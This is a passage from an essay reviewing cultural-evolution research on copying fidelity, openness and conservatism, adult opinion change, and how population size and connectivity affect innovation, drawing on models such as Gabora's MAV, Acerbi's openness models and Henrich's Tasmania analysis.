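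This result concerns how a capacity evolved. It doesn't show that a society that already has the capacity will discover more by copying more. Even in the model, accurate copying supports improvement only when combined with individual learning. If everyone only copied, the population would keep its knowledge but add nothing to it.

### How much invention a society needs

The psychologist Liane Gabora (1995) tried to find the best balance between copying and innovation using a simulation called MAV, described in *Meme and Variations*. In it, 100 agents on a grid try out bodily movements. Each of six body parts can move up, move down or stay still, which allows 729 actions, eight of which are tied for best. The agents start motionless. In each round, they either alter their current action or look for a neighbour with a better one to copy.

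Agents that only imitated stayed motionless for the whole run because no agent had done anything worth imitating. Agents that only invented improved at first, but they had not converged on the best actions even after 100 rounds, because each had to find for itself what others had already found. A society with equal rates of invention and imitation converged in 32 rounds. Convergence took 37 rounds with three inventions per imitation and 47 with three imitations per invention.

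Gabora concluded that the best ratio was probably about two inventions per imitation. This is an estimate between two ratios that did well, 1:1 and 3:1, and 3:1 led to faster improvement only until the twenty-first round. *How Does Culture Evolve?* (Gabora, 2024) reports that in a successor model, EVOC, the best ratio was about 1:1, and significantly lower for difficult problems. A problem is difficult if agents tend to get stuck on second-best solutions, or if the value of one movement depends on another.

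The 2:1 ratio also depends on how much each invention changes. MAV did best when an invention altered about one body part in six. It also depends on the assumptions that all agents share one fixed standard of success, can judge an action before adopting it, and never copy a worse one. These assumptions don't hold for morals, so we can't apply 2:1, or any other ratio, to a parliament or a church. The results at the extremes are more general, since any society that only imitates will run out of things to imitate.

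The ratio of invention to copying that produces the fastest convergence may also leave little variety. In MAV, the society ended with one or two different actions when a quarter of the attempts were inventions, and with seven or eight, nearly all of the best ones, when three quarters were. The extra actions are useless while the standard of success stays fixed, but could become valuable if it changed.

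Variety also depends on whom people copy. In EVOC, Gabora made one agent a broadcaster, whose actions every other agent could see. After 20 rounds, the agents were performing five different actions, compared with eight without a broadcaster, and 84 per cent were performing the most popular one, compared with 41 per cent. With five broadcasters, there were nine different actions, and 31 per cent of agents performed the most popular one. A society can therefore lose variety even if its members copy as accurately as before.

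In the EVOC simulations, societies improved faster when agents with successful inventions invented more and the others imitated more. By the sixtieth round, the agents had split into creators and conformers. Applying this policy to morals would be risky, because somebody would have to judge early on which inventions were succeeding, and could judge wrongly. Most slaveholders in 1700, for example, would have rejected the Quaker criticism of slavery and told the critics to imitate their neighbours.

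### Stability without accurate copying

According to cultural attraction theory, a rival account associated with the anthropologist Dan Sperber, stable traditions don't need accurate copying. On this view, people reconstruct what they learn, and a tradition stays stable because they tend to reconstruct it the same way. When Hawaiian speakers borrow an English word, for example, they turn *v* into *w* and *r* into *l*. Someone who hears a slightly odd pronunciation will still tend to produce the usual Hawaiian form. Likewise, children with similar intuitions about sharing might all arrive at the same norm from a few hints, and an observer would think they had copied it faithfully.

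In *Culture without copying or selection*, Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021) tested whether this can work in principle. They represented 100 cultural items as points in a square and replaced them all at every step, basing each new item on a randomly chosen old one. In one condition, the new item landed close to the old one but in a random direction, like a small copying error. The average position drifted over the long run, even when the errors were tiny. In another, items could move a long way but tended to move towards the centre, and the population soon gathered there and stayed. Accurate copying also produced long-term stability when the researchers added selection by basing each new item on whichever of two old ones was nearer the centre.

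When they mixed the two kinds of change without selection, more accurate copying strengthened the pull of the centre. Small errors seldom move an item away from the centre once it has arrived, so accurate copying helps to keep it there.

A weak pull can have large effects if it always points the same way. Suppose each learner shifts the teacher's norm 5 per cent of the way towards what feels natural. After 20 steps, only 36 per cent of the original distance from the natural view remains, and after 60 steps less than 5 per cent. A demanding norm, such as equal concern for strangers, could disappear in this way even if each learner copied it closely.

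Acerbi and de Courson, in *Weak content preferences stabilize culture*, examine what happens when such a preference competes with social influence. In one of their models, everyone looks at three other people and adopts the majority's view, and there is also a chance *α* of switching to view A because of its content. If a share *p* of the population holds A, the share changes at each step by

(1 − *p*)[*p*(2*p* − 1) + *α*].

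When *α* is above 1/8, this is positive for every *p* below 1, so A always spreads to the whole population. Below 1/8, A can get stuck as a minority view. A view that starts with few supporters settles at 20 per cent when *α* is 0.12, but eventually wins everyone over when *α* is 0.13. A slight increase in a moral view's appeal could therefore have no visible effect for years and then a sudden one. If the view is a matter of degree, such as how severely to punish theft, and people copy the average with some error, even the weakest steady preference eventually wins.

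In both models, the researchers choose what people are drawn towards, so neither model can show which values people find natural. Moral argument theory suggests that arguments about harm and fairness appeal to almost everyone, which would help to stabilise liberal norms. Buchanan and Powell's view suggests that people under threat are drawn towards suspicion of outsiders. Acerbi and colleagues add that real cultures have many such influences, which vary over time, so attraction doesn't imply that a culture will settle permanently.

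Experiments give some support to both schools. In *High-fidelity copying is not necessarily the key to cumulative cultural evolution*, Saldana, Fagot and colleagues (2019) gave chains of baboons and children a touchscreen task in which they had to avoid copying the pattern they had seen. They conclude that cumulative culture can arise with varying degrees of fidelity. The children's chains also converged, because children favoured certain shapes from the start. But *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of laboratory work on cultural evolution, reports that performance is more likely to improve over successive learners with accurate methods such as teaching or language.

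The disagreement may partly be about different kinds of tradition. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, point out that people change stories a lot when they retell them but copy first names almost exactly. According to Cognition and Culture's *'Cultural Evolution in the Digital Age' Book Club*, Acerbi thinks exact copying matters most for problems with few obvious solutions, such as building a seaworthy canoe, where a small error ruins the result. Most people could reconstruct a rule against hurting people for fun from very little, so it depends less on exact copying. A secret ballot is more like the canoe. If voters can prove how they voted, bribery and intimidation work again, and someone who has never seen an election might not foresee that. Accurate copying is therefore probably more important for moral institutions than for simple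 moral ideas.

### What counts as a copy of "be fair"

All of this assumes we can say how accurate a copy is. *Understanding Cultural Fidelity* (Charbonneau 2019) distinguishes three things researchers mean by fidelity. Episodic fidelity is how closely a learner's trait resembles the teacher's on one occasion. Propensity fidelity is the tendency of a way of learning, such as imitation, to produce close copies. Generalized fidelity is a single overall score for a way of learning, or for a whole species, whatever is being learned.

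Charbonneau accepts the first two but argues that the third, as researchers currently use it, doesn't work. Two pots may be nearly identical as containers for liquid but very different in decoration, so how similar an archaeologist scores them depends on what she wants to explain. Scores for different kinds of tradition can't be compared either. Linguists can count the letters that differ between two words and archaeologists can measure the angle of a notch in an arrowhead, but there is no common unit for converting one measurement into the other.

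Measured fidelity also depends on how finely traits are categorized. In *Fidelity and the grain problem in cultural evolution*, Charbonneau and Bourrat (2021) sort the traits of one imaginary set of learners into finer or coarser categories. The chance that a learner matches the model is 0.33 with five categories, 0.68 with three and 0.95 with one, although the learners have done the same thing each time. Accuracy in fine detail guarantees accuracy at a coarser level, but the reverse is not true. For example, a potter can copy "red" correctly but get the shade wrong.

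Someone who learns a value from another person may copy its wording, its verdicts or the reasons behind it. Suppose a teacher tells three pupils to be fair, always divides food equally, and explains that nobody's hunger matters more than anyone else's. The first pupil repeats "be fair" but gives the most food to whoever worked hardest, and so has copied only the wording. The second never uses the word and divides food equally because her religion requires it, so she has copied only the verdict. The third accepts the teacher's reason but concludes that the hungriest person should get the most. He has copied the reason, and also the wording if he still calls this fairness, but not the verdict.

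A society that wants to keep the value "be fair" stable therefore has to choose what to preserve. Wording is the easiest to copy exactly, but it leaves much open about how to apply the value. The text of the Fourteenth Amendment, for instance, stayed the same while courts changed the verdicts they drew from it. Verdicts are more definite, but a list of them doesn't cover cases nobody foresaw, so learners have to reconstruct the principle when one comes up. Cultural attraction theory predicts that they will fill the gap with whatever seems natural to them.

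Copying reasons accurately can even cause innovation. Someone who has fully absorbed the idea that like cases deserve like treatment can use it to criticise the verdicts they were taught with it, as the third pupil did. But this depends on the reason, since a person who faithfully learns that the elders are always right has a reason to reject every new argument the elders dislike.

The tradeoff returns for values because, unlike tools, they can contradict each other. People who adopt the bow can keep the spear, but nobody can consistently believe that slavery is both permissible and wrong. Suppose a society has settled views on 20 moral questions and can adopt a new view only when an old one lapses. With copying fidelity *f*, there are 20(1 − *f*) openings per generation, which is two at a fidelity of 0.9 and one every five generations at 0.99. This is the same formula as for copying errors,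 and it applies however many moral innovators the society has.

But accurate copying alone does not end innovation, because people who have learned a value perfectly can still hear an argument against it and accept it. In the toy model, *f* is the chance that a trait survives, which for a value depends both on how accurately people learn it and on whether they later change their minds. Many of the adults who signed Manchester's 1788 petition against the slave trade had presumably learned quite accurately in childhood that the trade was acceptable.

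## How a population becomes closed to new values

Manchester's petitioners must have been willing to hear a case against what they had learned as children. People partly learn this willingness from one another. A child may grow up hearing that a decent person considers every side, or that a decent person does not listen to heretics. People can pass on either value, but the second is harder to lose because someone who has learned not to listen is unlikely to learn otherwise from anyone else.

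*Cultural evolution developing its own rules* (Ghirlanda, Enquist and Nakamaru, 2006) presents a simple mathematical model in which individuals copy each other's traits, including how readily they copy (openness) and how readily others copy them (persuasiveness). The population quickly becomes harder to influence and better at influencing others, although nobody aims at this and no genes favour it. Researchers in this field call such people "conservative" in a non-political sense, which would include a revolutionary who never reconsiders anything.

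Ghirlanda, Acerbi and colleagues (2010), in *The Sometimes Evitable Route to Conservatism and Persuasiveness*, later explained why low openness matters more than high persuasiveness. Take a person with openness *p* and persuasiveness *q*, in a population where the averages are *P* and *Q*. At each encounter, this person copies someone else with probability *pQ*, and so keeps the same outlook for 1/(*pQ*) encounters on average. Other people copy that outlook with probability *Pq* per encounter. Before giving it up, the person therefore passes it on

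*Pq* / (*pQ*)

times. If all four numbers are 0.5, a person keeps an outlook for four encounters and passes it on once. Raising *q* to 1, its maximum, means passing it on twice. Cutting *p* to 0.05 means keeping it for 40 encounters and passing it on ten times. Closed people spread their outlook mainly by holding it for so long, and the outlook they spread includes being closed.

The critics Julian Xue and Andre Costopoulos tested whether this result depended on the model's simplicity. They added copying errors, let people change only a little at each encounter, and gave them fixed neighbours. Openness and persuasiveness ended up within about 0.1 of the original results. They also found conditions under which a population keeps a variety of views. When Ghirlanda and colleagues repeated that work, variety survived only if copying someone with a different view reset the copier's openness to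 a random value. Open people do most of the copying, so a random reset usually makes the copier less open. Variety survived because hardly anyone was learning from anyone else, so a society with many moral outlooks may be no more open than a society with one.

### When learners stay open

Ghirlanda and colleagues accept that real people do not become completely closed. To explain what could keep people open, Acerbi and colleagues proposed that people have to learn a good deal before anyone wants to copy them, so someone who closes too early has little to pass on.

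In the first model, people have little to learn, and the population tends strongly to become closed. Each person is either open to learning from others or conservative, and either effective or ineffective at passing on traits. Everyone starts life open and ineffective. When an open person meets an effective one, there is a fixed probability that the open person copies one of the other's two traits, chosen at random. Conservative people never become open again, so someone who becomes effective first and conservative later spends the rest of life influencing others without learning from them. Someone who becomes conservative first never becomes effective.

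With 100 encounters in a lifetime and an adoption probability of 0.5, the population settles with 46 per cent of people conservative and effective and only 4 per cent open and effective. The model's rules imply that another 46 per cent are conservative and ineffective, and that the last 4 per cent are newcomers who have learned nothing yet. In total, 92 per cent of people are conservative and no longer learn from anyone.

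We can derive the 4 per cent from the same rules. To keep up their numbers, conservative and effective people must each convert, on average, one open and effective person before they die. In a life of *L* encounters, about *L* people observe each of them. If a share *x* of those observers are open and effective, the adoption probability is *a*, and half of all adoptions pass on conservatism, then *Lxa*/2 must equal 1, which gives

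*x* = 2 / (*La*).

With *L* at 100 and *a* at 0.5, *x* is 0.04. If the share of open people rose above this, conservatives would make more than one convert each, and the share would fall again.

In the second model, people have many traits. Each trait pairs a feature, which might be an opinion or a way of dressing, with a preference for that feature. Both range from 0 to 1. The probability that an observer copies someone is the average, over all *M* pairs, of the observer's preference multiplied by the other person's feature:

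*P* = (1/*M*) Σ *p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ.

Suppose a speaker scores 0.8 for eloquence and 0.5 for an unusual view about animals, and a listener's preferences for these traits are 0.9 and 0.2. The chance of copying is (0.72 + 0.10)/2, or 0.41. The listener may adopt the view about animals despite having little liking for it, because the listener decides whether to copy the speaker as a whole. The listener may also adopt the speaker's preferences, including a low regard for other people's traits.

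Newcomers in this model start with every preference at 1, which makes them eager to learn, and every feature at 0, so nobody copies them. How fast they learn depends on what Acerbi and colleagues call the efficiency of transmission, the probability that a learner takes over any given feature or preference in one encounter. With ten feature-preference pairs, a learner takes over about five of each per encounter at an efficiency of 0.5, and about one of each at 0.1. Efficiency is different from copying fidelity, because a learner who takes over fewer features and preferences may copy them just as accurately.

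Acerbi and colleagues simulated 100 people over 10,000 time steps. People lived for an average of 100 encounters, and their traits changed slightly at random. With ten pairs to learn, openness lasted at an efficiency of 0.25 but collapsed at 0.5. It was also low at 0.05, probably because the measure reflects how often people copy, and willing learners found hardly anyone who knew enough to be worth copying. With one pair, openness survived only if almost nothing passed between people, whereas with 50 it survived even at very high efficiency.

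If learning is gradual, people who stay open longer pick up more of the features that others like. They become the most copied people and pass on their openness along with those features. If learning is very fast, a newcomer picks up an older person's attractive features and closed attitudes in the same few encounters, and then has no reason to keep learning. A short creed that one charismatic teacher can pass on in an afternoon, together with contempt for all other teachers, resembles the fast case. A legal or religious tradition that takes years to learn from many teachers is more like the gradual case, as long as students gain influence by learning it rather than by inheriting a title.

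These parallels are loose because the traits in the model have no content and people meet at random rather than through families, churches or parties. Nobody in it adopts a view because the argument for it is good, or drops one because it did harm. Acerbi and colleagues knew of no data directly on their predictions about the size of a culture and the speed of learning, but they cite indirect support from personality studies. Older people score lower on openness to experience, and personality changes more between the ages of 30 and 50 than between 50 and 70. Memory and reasoning speed decline at a steady rate, so ageing brains alone would not explain why personality change slows.

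Old people can hold change back, but in later simulations from the same line of research, they also passed on most of what the young went on to change. These simulations varied the average life from 25 to 400 encounters. Populations with shorter lives generally changed faster, since more of their members were young and open. But when lives were very short, new traits often died with their inventors before anyone copied them, and change slowed again. In another set of runs, learners met three people and learned from either the oldest or the one nearest their own age. Learning from the oldest preserved more traits, and the culture changed about as fast as when people met at random, or sometimes faster. Learning from people of the same age produced a smaller culture that changed more slowly.

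### Whether adults change their minds

If adults are mostly closed, public opinion should change chiefly through cohort replacement, as older people die and younger people with different views take their place. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested this on 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same American adults three times over four years. If people change their views for good, their second answer should predict their third better than their first does. If they have settled views and their answers just vary a little, the first and second answers should predict the third equally well.

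About 40 per cent of the questions showed no sign of lasting change, and most of the rest showed very little. Of 2,259 people asked whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion, 257 gave a different answer in the second interview. If all of these changes were temporary, about half of those people should have kept their new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the surplus of 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. This is probably an undercount, because some people who had truly changed are among the half expected to keep their new answer by chance. If everyone who truly changed kept the new answer, the estimate rises to 37 people, or 1.6 per cent. The surplus was below 1 per cent on most questions and never above 5.

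The questions with the most lasting change were about confidence in the president's administration, confidence in banks, and the chance of finding a good job. The surveys ran from 2006 to 2014, when the administration and the economy also changed. Gay rights were the main moral exception. All six questions on the subject showed lasting change, while leading politicians were publicly changing their positions.

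Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, repeated the test with a different statistical method, analysing each of the survey's three panels separately. Settled views explained the answers better in 71 per cent of 536 cases and lasting change in 16 per cent, and the rest were inconclusive. Settled views explained the answers better in all three panels for 69 questions. Lasting change did so for only three, which asked about reading a newspaper, owning a gun and going to a bar.

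Evidence that people become closed to new values as they age is weaker. Kiley and Vaisey found at least some lasting change on 108 survey questions, but the amount differed consistently by age on only 22. Younger people changed more on 14 of those, and on some, such as whether most people can be trusted, lasting change disappeared after the age of 30. Older people changed more on the other eight, including whether ageing parents should live with their children, which many people may not think about until they have to. The survey includes only people aged 18 and over, so it would miss any closing that happens in childhood.

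Four years is a short time to look for moral change. *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch 2023) used six panel studies that ran for much longer. It found strong evidence of lasting change in adults as they move through life, but this change was small compared with the stable differences between people, and people's answers also fluctuated a lot from year to year. Some of the change within individuals in the German surveys could therefore have been temporary. Kiley and Vaisey also acknowledge that their method would not count a shift as lasting change if everyone moved in the same direction by the same amount.

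Surveys that question new samples of people over several decades can detect such shifts. In *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, Hout (2022) compared 283 measures of Americans' attitudes and behaviour between 1972 and 2018. For 195 of the measures (69 per cent), differences between birth cohorts were larger than changes within them. For approval of gay marriage, the two were equal.

Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on Hard-to-Discuss Topics Change More via Cohort Replacement*, extended the comparison to 56 questions in eight countries between 1981 and 2020. They compared a statistical model in which each cohort's opinion stays fixed with one in which it can change steadily over time, and calculated how much of the second model's explanatory power the first retained. For American opinion on homosexuality, the fixed model retained about 67 per cent, so adults changing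 their minds contributed to the shift, but differences between generations contributed more. In Sweden the contributions were about equal. The researchers also asked 802 people how hard it would be for most people in their country to discuss each question. Opinion on the harder topics, which often included abortion, euthanasia and suicide, tended to change more through cohort replacement. The effect was modest, and the surveys don't show whether people hold views on these topics more deeply or hear fewer arguments about them.

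These results fit poorly with a simple reading of moral argument theory. In the earlier worked example with constant rates, about 5 per cent of the population would change their minds in the first two years, well above what Kiley and Vaisey found on most questions. The theory probably fits only if the rates are slower, or if young people are much easier to persuade than their parents.

The surveys also don't show whether a society contains many slightly open people or a few very open ones. Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2026), in *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data to understand individual belief change*, examined American support for legalising marijuana, which rose from roughly 35 per cent in 2006 to nearly 60 per cent less than ten years later. They ran a million simulations of how individuals might have changed during the panel surveys. The 911 that closely matched the real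 answers ranged from small changes in many people to large changes in a few. They then ran simulations based on three survey questions, about marijuana, abortion and spending on immigration control, in which they knew exactly which people had changed. Their method typically identified only 36 to 61 per cent of those people, depending on the question.

### Rare deaths and ready-made values

If opinion changes mainly through cohort replacement, change depends on people dying and on newcomers learning different beliefs from their elders. Either condition could fail. The philosopher William MacAskill has discussed both immortality and designed successors as ways for values to last.

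Suppose that adults live for 60 years after coming of age, with equal numbers at every age, and that nobody changes their mind. At first, 30 per cent of adults hold a certain moral view, but 80 per cent of each year's new adults hold it. After twenty years, new adults have replaced a third of the adult population, and support has risen to 47 per cent. If adult life lasted 600 years instead, support would be only 32 per cent after twenty years and would take two centuries to reach 47 per cent.

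In Acerbi and colleagues' first model, longer lives would also make people less open on average. If people had 1,000 encounters in a lifetime instead of 100, the share who are open and effective would fall from 4 per cent to 0.4 per cent by the formula above. Conservatives would have ten times as long to make the one convert they need to replace themselves. In the second model, long-lived people might offset this by building up a culture so large that learners had to stay open for centuries to master it, but nobody appears to have tested whether the culture would grow fast enough.

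A society without deaths or newcomers could still change its values by persuasion. If 1 per cent of the remaining opponents changed their minds permanently each year, support would rise from 30 to 43 per cent in twenty years. That rate is probably high for most of the questions Kiley and Vaisey studied, but American opinion on gay rights shows that adults can change when an issue becomes prominent and public figures change sides. People can also reach a new view by thinking alone, but the models leave this out, so in them someone who has stopped learning from others changes only at random, if at all.

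If newcomers arrived with their values already formed, the other condition would no longer hold. If 30 per cent of existing adults held a view and each year's newcomers held it in the same proportion, support would stay at 30 per cent however many people died. The second model preserves openness because newcomers must stay open to become influential, and they would no longer need to. Acerbi and colleagues give this as one reason the 2006 model produced such extreme conservatism, since some versions of it made everyone equally effective from birth.

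Nothing in the models makes good values more likely than bad ones to be in place when a population closes. Someone who thought a society's values were already good might still welcome closure, because closed people are harder to talk into cruelty as well as out of it.

In the first model, designers could not keep a population open for long by giving newcomers complete values and an open mind. Even if everyone started life both open and effective, the rules imply that the population would settle at 4 per cent open and 96 per cent conservative, because newcomers would learn conservatism from the people around them. To keep successors open, designers would have to make them unable to learn conservatism from others.

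## Population size, connection and the supply of new ideas

Even people willing to adopt a new view have to meet someone who holds one. Their chance of doing so depends partly on the size of the population and on who learns from whom. Most research on this concerns tools, and much of it starts from one model of how a population can lose a useful skill.

### Henrich's model

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modelled a population of *N* people who learn a skill such as making fishhooks. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person, and nearly everyone falls short, most commonly by an amount *a*. Luck, guesswork and experiment make the results vary around that amount, and *b* measures how widely. A few learners may surpass the person they copied, and the best learner becomes the model for the next generation.

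Two distances decide whether average skill rises. Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. On this curve, the best of *N* people stands about *b* ln *N* above the average, where ln is the natural logarithm. The average learner ends up *a* − 0.577*b* below the person copied. (The 0.577 is a mathematical constant, and it appears because the long upper tail pulls the average above the most common result.) Subtracting the second distance from the first gives the change in average skill per generation:

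−*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*).

This is positive only if

*N* > exp(*a*/*b* − 0.577).

A skill with *a*/*b* of 7 therefore needs about 616 learners, and a harder one with *a*/*b* of 9 needs about 4,550. If *b* is 1 and there are 1,000 learners, the most skilled person is 6.9 above the average. Learners of the easier skill end up 6.4 below that person on average, so average skill rises by 0.5 per generation. For the harder skill the gap is 8.4, so average skill falls by 1.5 per generation.

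The threshold population size depends on how often a learner surpasses the model they copy. About one learner in 1,100 does so when *a*/*b* is 7, and about one in 8,100 when it is 9. A population at either threshold produces such a learner slightly more than once every two generations. Smaller populations produce them less often, and lose more in between than these learners restore.

Of the two kinds of copying error, a larger *a* makes decline more likely, while a larger *b* makes improvement more likely because people who make different mistakes occasionally improve on what they copied. If *b* rises from 1 to 1.2 while *a* stays at 7, the threshold falls from 616 people to about 192.

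In the model, skill rises or falls forever, which is unrealistic. In the tutorial *Model 9*, Mesoudi suggests letting *a* grow as a skill becomes more complex. Improvement would then stop when *a*/*b* reached 0.577 + ln *N*, which is about 7.5 for 1,000 people and 14.4 for a million. By this measure, the hardest skill a million people could sustain is less than twice as hard as the hardest that 1,000 could.

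### Tasmania

Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. People 200 kilometres away on the mainland had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and many kinds of net. Tasmanians had once made more kinds of tools, including bone tools dating back at least 18,000 years. At a site called Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago. By 4,000 years ago there were fifteen, and bone tools disappeared soon afterwards.

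Henrich assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities and attributes the losses to isolation, which left Tasmanians with fewer people to learn from. He starts from an estimate of 4,000 inhabitants at European contact. Leaving out children, older people and whichever sex did not practise a given skill, he arrives at about 800 learners. By his formula, they could sustain skills with *a*/*b* up to about 7.3. The easier skill in the example above would go on improving slowly, as Tasmanian stone tools did, and the harder one would decay. (Henrich describes 4,000 learners as slowly improving the harder skill, but his formula gives a slight loss at that size. The slip doesn't affect his argument, which needs only a large enough pool before the seas rose.)

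The model fits the direction of change, but Henrich had no measurements of *a* or *b* for any of these tools. The archaeology is also disputed. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, and many archaeologists infer that people stopped fishing. Bassett has argued that the bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals, so Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich replies that seal bones still appear after the fish bones stop, and that his case doesn't depend on fishing.

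Other archaeologists think Tasmanians gave up tools for good reasons. One suggested that grease and ochre protected people from the cold better than clothing did. Henrich counters with the example of Tierra del Fuego, which is further south and at least as harsh. Its people also hunted seals and used grease, but they had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with larger groups to the north. This is good evidence that climate isn't the whole explanation, though the two places may differ in many ways besides population.

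### The dispute over population size

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. In simulations where learners copy the majority, or only a parent, population size has no effect on skill. When learners copy at random, population size affects skill only within a certain range. Vaesen and colleagues cite field studies in which people in small-scale societies learn mainly from their parents. They add that a population with fewer experts need not abandon a difficult tool. If fishers who once netted 100 fish a day now catch 90, they can practise more, trade with neighbours or accept the smaller catch.

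In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply that people seldom learn in only one way. In the field studies they review, children learn first from their families and later from someone more skilled, if they meet such a person. They are more likely to do so in a larger population. Henrich and colleagues also point out that some tools become useless when people lose the knowledge of a single part, such as the string of a bow.

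Henrich had already considered learners who sometimes copy the best person and otherwise copy their parents. He found that skill changes more slowly but the threshold stays the same. The threshold stays the same only because his equation includes no loss when children copy their parents. If they fall short of their parents too, a population must be larger to sustain the same skill.

Laboratory experiments mostly support Henrich. Several teams have given groups of different sizes tasks such as tying knots, solving jigsaw puzzles and building virtual totem poles. Larger groups generally did better, and smaller ones were more likely to lose what they had learned. In one experiment, researchers showed groups how to make a simple tool with a low reward and a complex tool with a high one. Small groups were much more likely to settle for the simple tool and permanently lose the complex one. Participants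 could choose whom to learn from and often did not copy the most skilled person, so the effect doesn't depend on Henrich's most extreme assumption, that everyone does. One study found no effect of group size, which Henrich and colleagues attribute to the ease of its task.

Evidence from real societies is more divided. Kline and Boyd (2010) found that population size predicted the complexity of technology in Oceania. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found the same in 40 farming and herding groups. But studies of hunter-gatherers tend to find that the risk of running out of food predicts toolkits better than population size does. According to a review quoted in *Expanding the causal menu*, more than two-thirds of tests do not support the population hypothesis.

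Henrich and colleagues object that many of these tests counted the wrong people. The model concerns everyone who shares information about a skill, and several of the hunter-gatherer groups traded and intermarried with neighbours whom the researchers counted separately. The counts may also be wrong. The critics' source matches an older survey for only one of 15 Californian groups, and it lists 360 North Foothills Yokuts where the survey lists 3,900.

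These faults are serious and make the negative results hard to interpret. But the defence also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because supporters of the hypothesis can blame almost any negative result on contact that nobody measured. A fair test would measure contact between groups before comparing their tools.

Contact also matters within a population. In Henrich's model, learners can find the best person in the whole population, whereas real learners choose from the people they know. Baldini concluded from a later model that the size of a learner's network and the rate of copying errors often matter more than population size. A village of 500 where everyone can watch the best potter might keep a technique that would be lost in a city where few people can.

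### When more connection means fewer ideas

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) tested whether it is best for people to connect as widely as possible. They put 144 students in Montpellier into groups of six. Each student had 72 attempts to improve a remedy for an imaginary virus by combining three ingredients. Good combinations unlocked new ingredients along two separate lines, A and B, which made better remedies possible. After the third ingredient on either line, players could unlock more only by combining the two lines.

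In twelve groups, everyone saw everyone else's remedies after each attempt. Each of the other twelve groups consisted of three pairs, and for the first 36 attempts players saw only their partner's remedies. After that, players took turns visiting another pair for three attempts before returning to their own.

| Groups that found | Fully connected | Partly connected |
|---|---|---|
| The third ingredient on line A | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
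| The third ingredient on line B | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Both | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

The fully connected groups did better at first. When somebody found a useful ingredient, the others usually adopted it within two attempts, so the whole group pursued the same line. By then, trying the other line meant accepting a lower score, and hardly anyone persisted with it. These groups found their best remedy after only 35 attempts on average and did not develop alternatives to it. The separated pairs often pursued different lines, and a visitor could then bring the two lines together. All seven groups that found both third ingredients went on to combine them.

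Separation did not always help. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs happened to choose the same line. In the other two, the pairs started on different lines, but visits led them all to work on the same one before the group had finished both.

Derex and Boyd designed the game so that the best results required both lines and players could easily learn each other's recipes. In an earlier experiment by Mason and Watts, better-connected groups did better at a different kind of task. Participants searched a map on which anyone could reach any point in one move, so a group stuck in a poor area could leave at once. Separation is therefore most useful when early choices close off later ones. Small isolated groups also risk losing skills that are hard to learn.

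Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, put both effects into one simulation. They divided 600 agents into 1, 5, 10 or 60 equal groups and let agents occasionally visit other groups. Agents invented items along the branches of a tree and copied items from others in their group. Copying sometimes produced a simpler version, and complex items were harder to copy accurately. The researchers also varied how many different items an agent needed before it could invent something more complex.

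When inventing required no variety, the single group of 600 reached the greatest complexity, because among so many learners someone was likely to copy a difficult item correctly. When an agent needed about eight different items to build on an item of complexity 5, five groups of 120 did best. When it needed about thirteen, ten groups of 60 did best. Sixty groups of ten never did best, because they kept losing their complex items. More frequent visits between groups reduced the benefit of dividing the population, because the groups became alike before they had developed anything different.

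The best degree of division thus depends on how much invention relies on variety, and nobody has measured that for a real society, let alone for its morals. But the pattern appears in more than one simulation. In *Cultural selection shapes network structure*, more connected groups became more proficient but kept fewer different skills. In *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, the average payoff was highest at a moderate number of neighbours, even though the most developed trait kept improving with more connections. A society that judged itself by its greatest achievement might therefore not notice that it was producing fewer new ideas.

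### The paradox of diversity

People who know different things have more to combine, but they find it harder to work together. Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues (2022), in *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, call this the paradox of diversity. They focus on differences in what people have learned, including their beliefs, skills and values. These differences may or may not follow differences in ancestry.

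In their model, each person has a limited capacity to learn and can use it on one subject or divide it among several. Someone with capacity for 12 units of knowledge could learn 12 units of one subject or 3 units of each of four. Specialists collectively know more than generalists, but two specialists in different subjects share no knowledge and struggle to coordinate. A larger population can support narrower specialists. A small town may need a doctor who knows a little about everything, while New York can support one who treats a single part of the kidney.

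Small-scale societies divide knowledge too. *The origins of human cumulative culture* describes a BaYaka population in Congo whose members together knew 32 medicinal plants, although no individual knew them all. Such a society can keep more knowledge than any one person could remember, but this depends on people being willing to consult one another.

Differences in values may hinder the exchange of ideas more than differences in knowledge do. A kidney specialist and a heart specialist can usually agree that the patient should live. If they disagreed about that, each would have less reason to listen to the other, and their different knowledge would be little use. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues warn that without common goals, ideas stop spreading through a network.

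A varied society also has to tolerate some ideas that are worse than others. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues compare it to a population of finches whose beaks vary in size. Some finches have beaks poorly suited to the available nuts, but they may be the ones that can eat if the nuts change. The comparison gives people who think their values are right a reason to preserve dissent, provided they admit that circumstances may change, but less reason to tolerate dissent that does serious harm in the meantime.

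### A billion people and one source

A headcount is therefore a poor guide to how much variation a society can supply. Researchers instead use effective population size, the number of independent learners and models who contribute variation. It can exceed a village's headcount if the villagers also learn from neighbouring villages, and it can be tiny in a country where everyone learns from the same few people.

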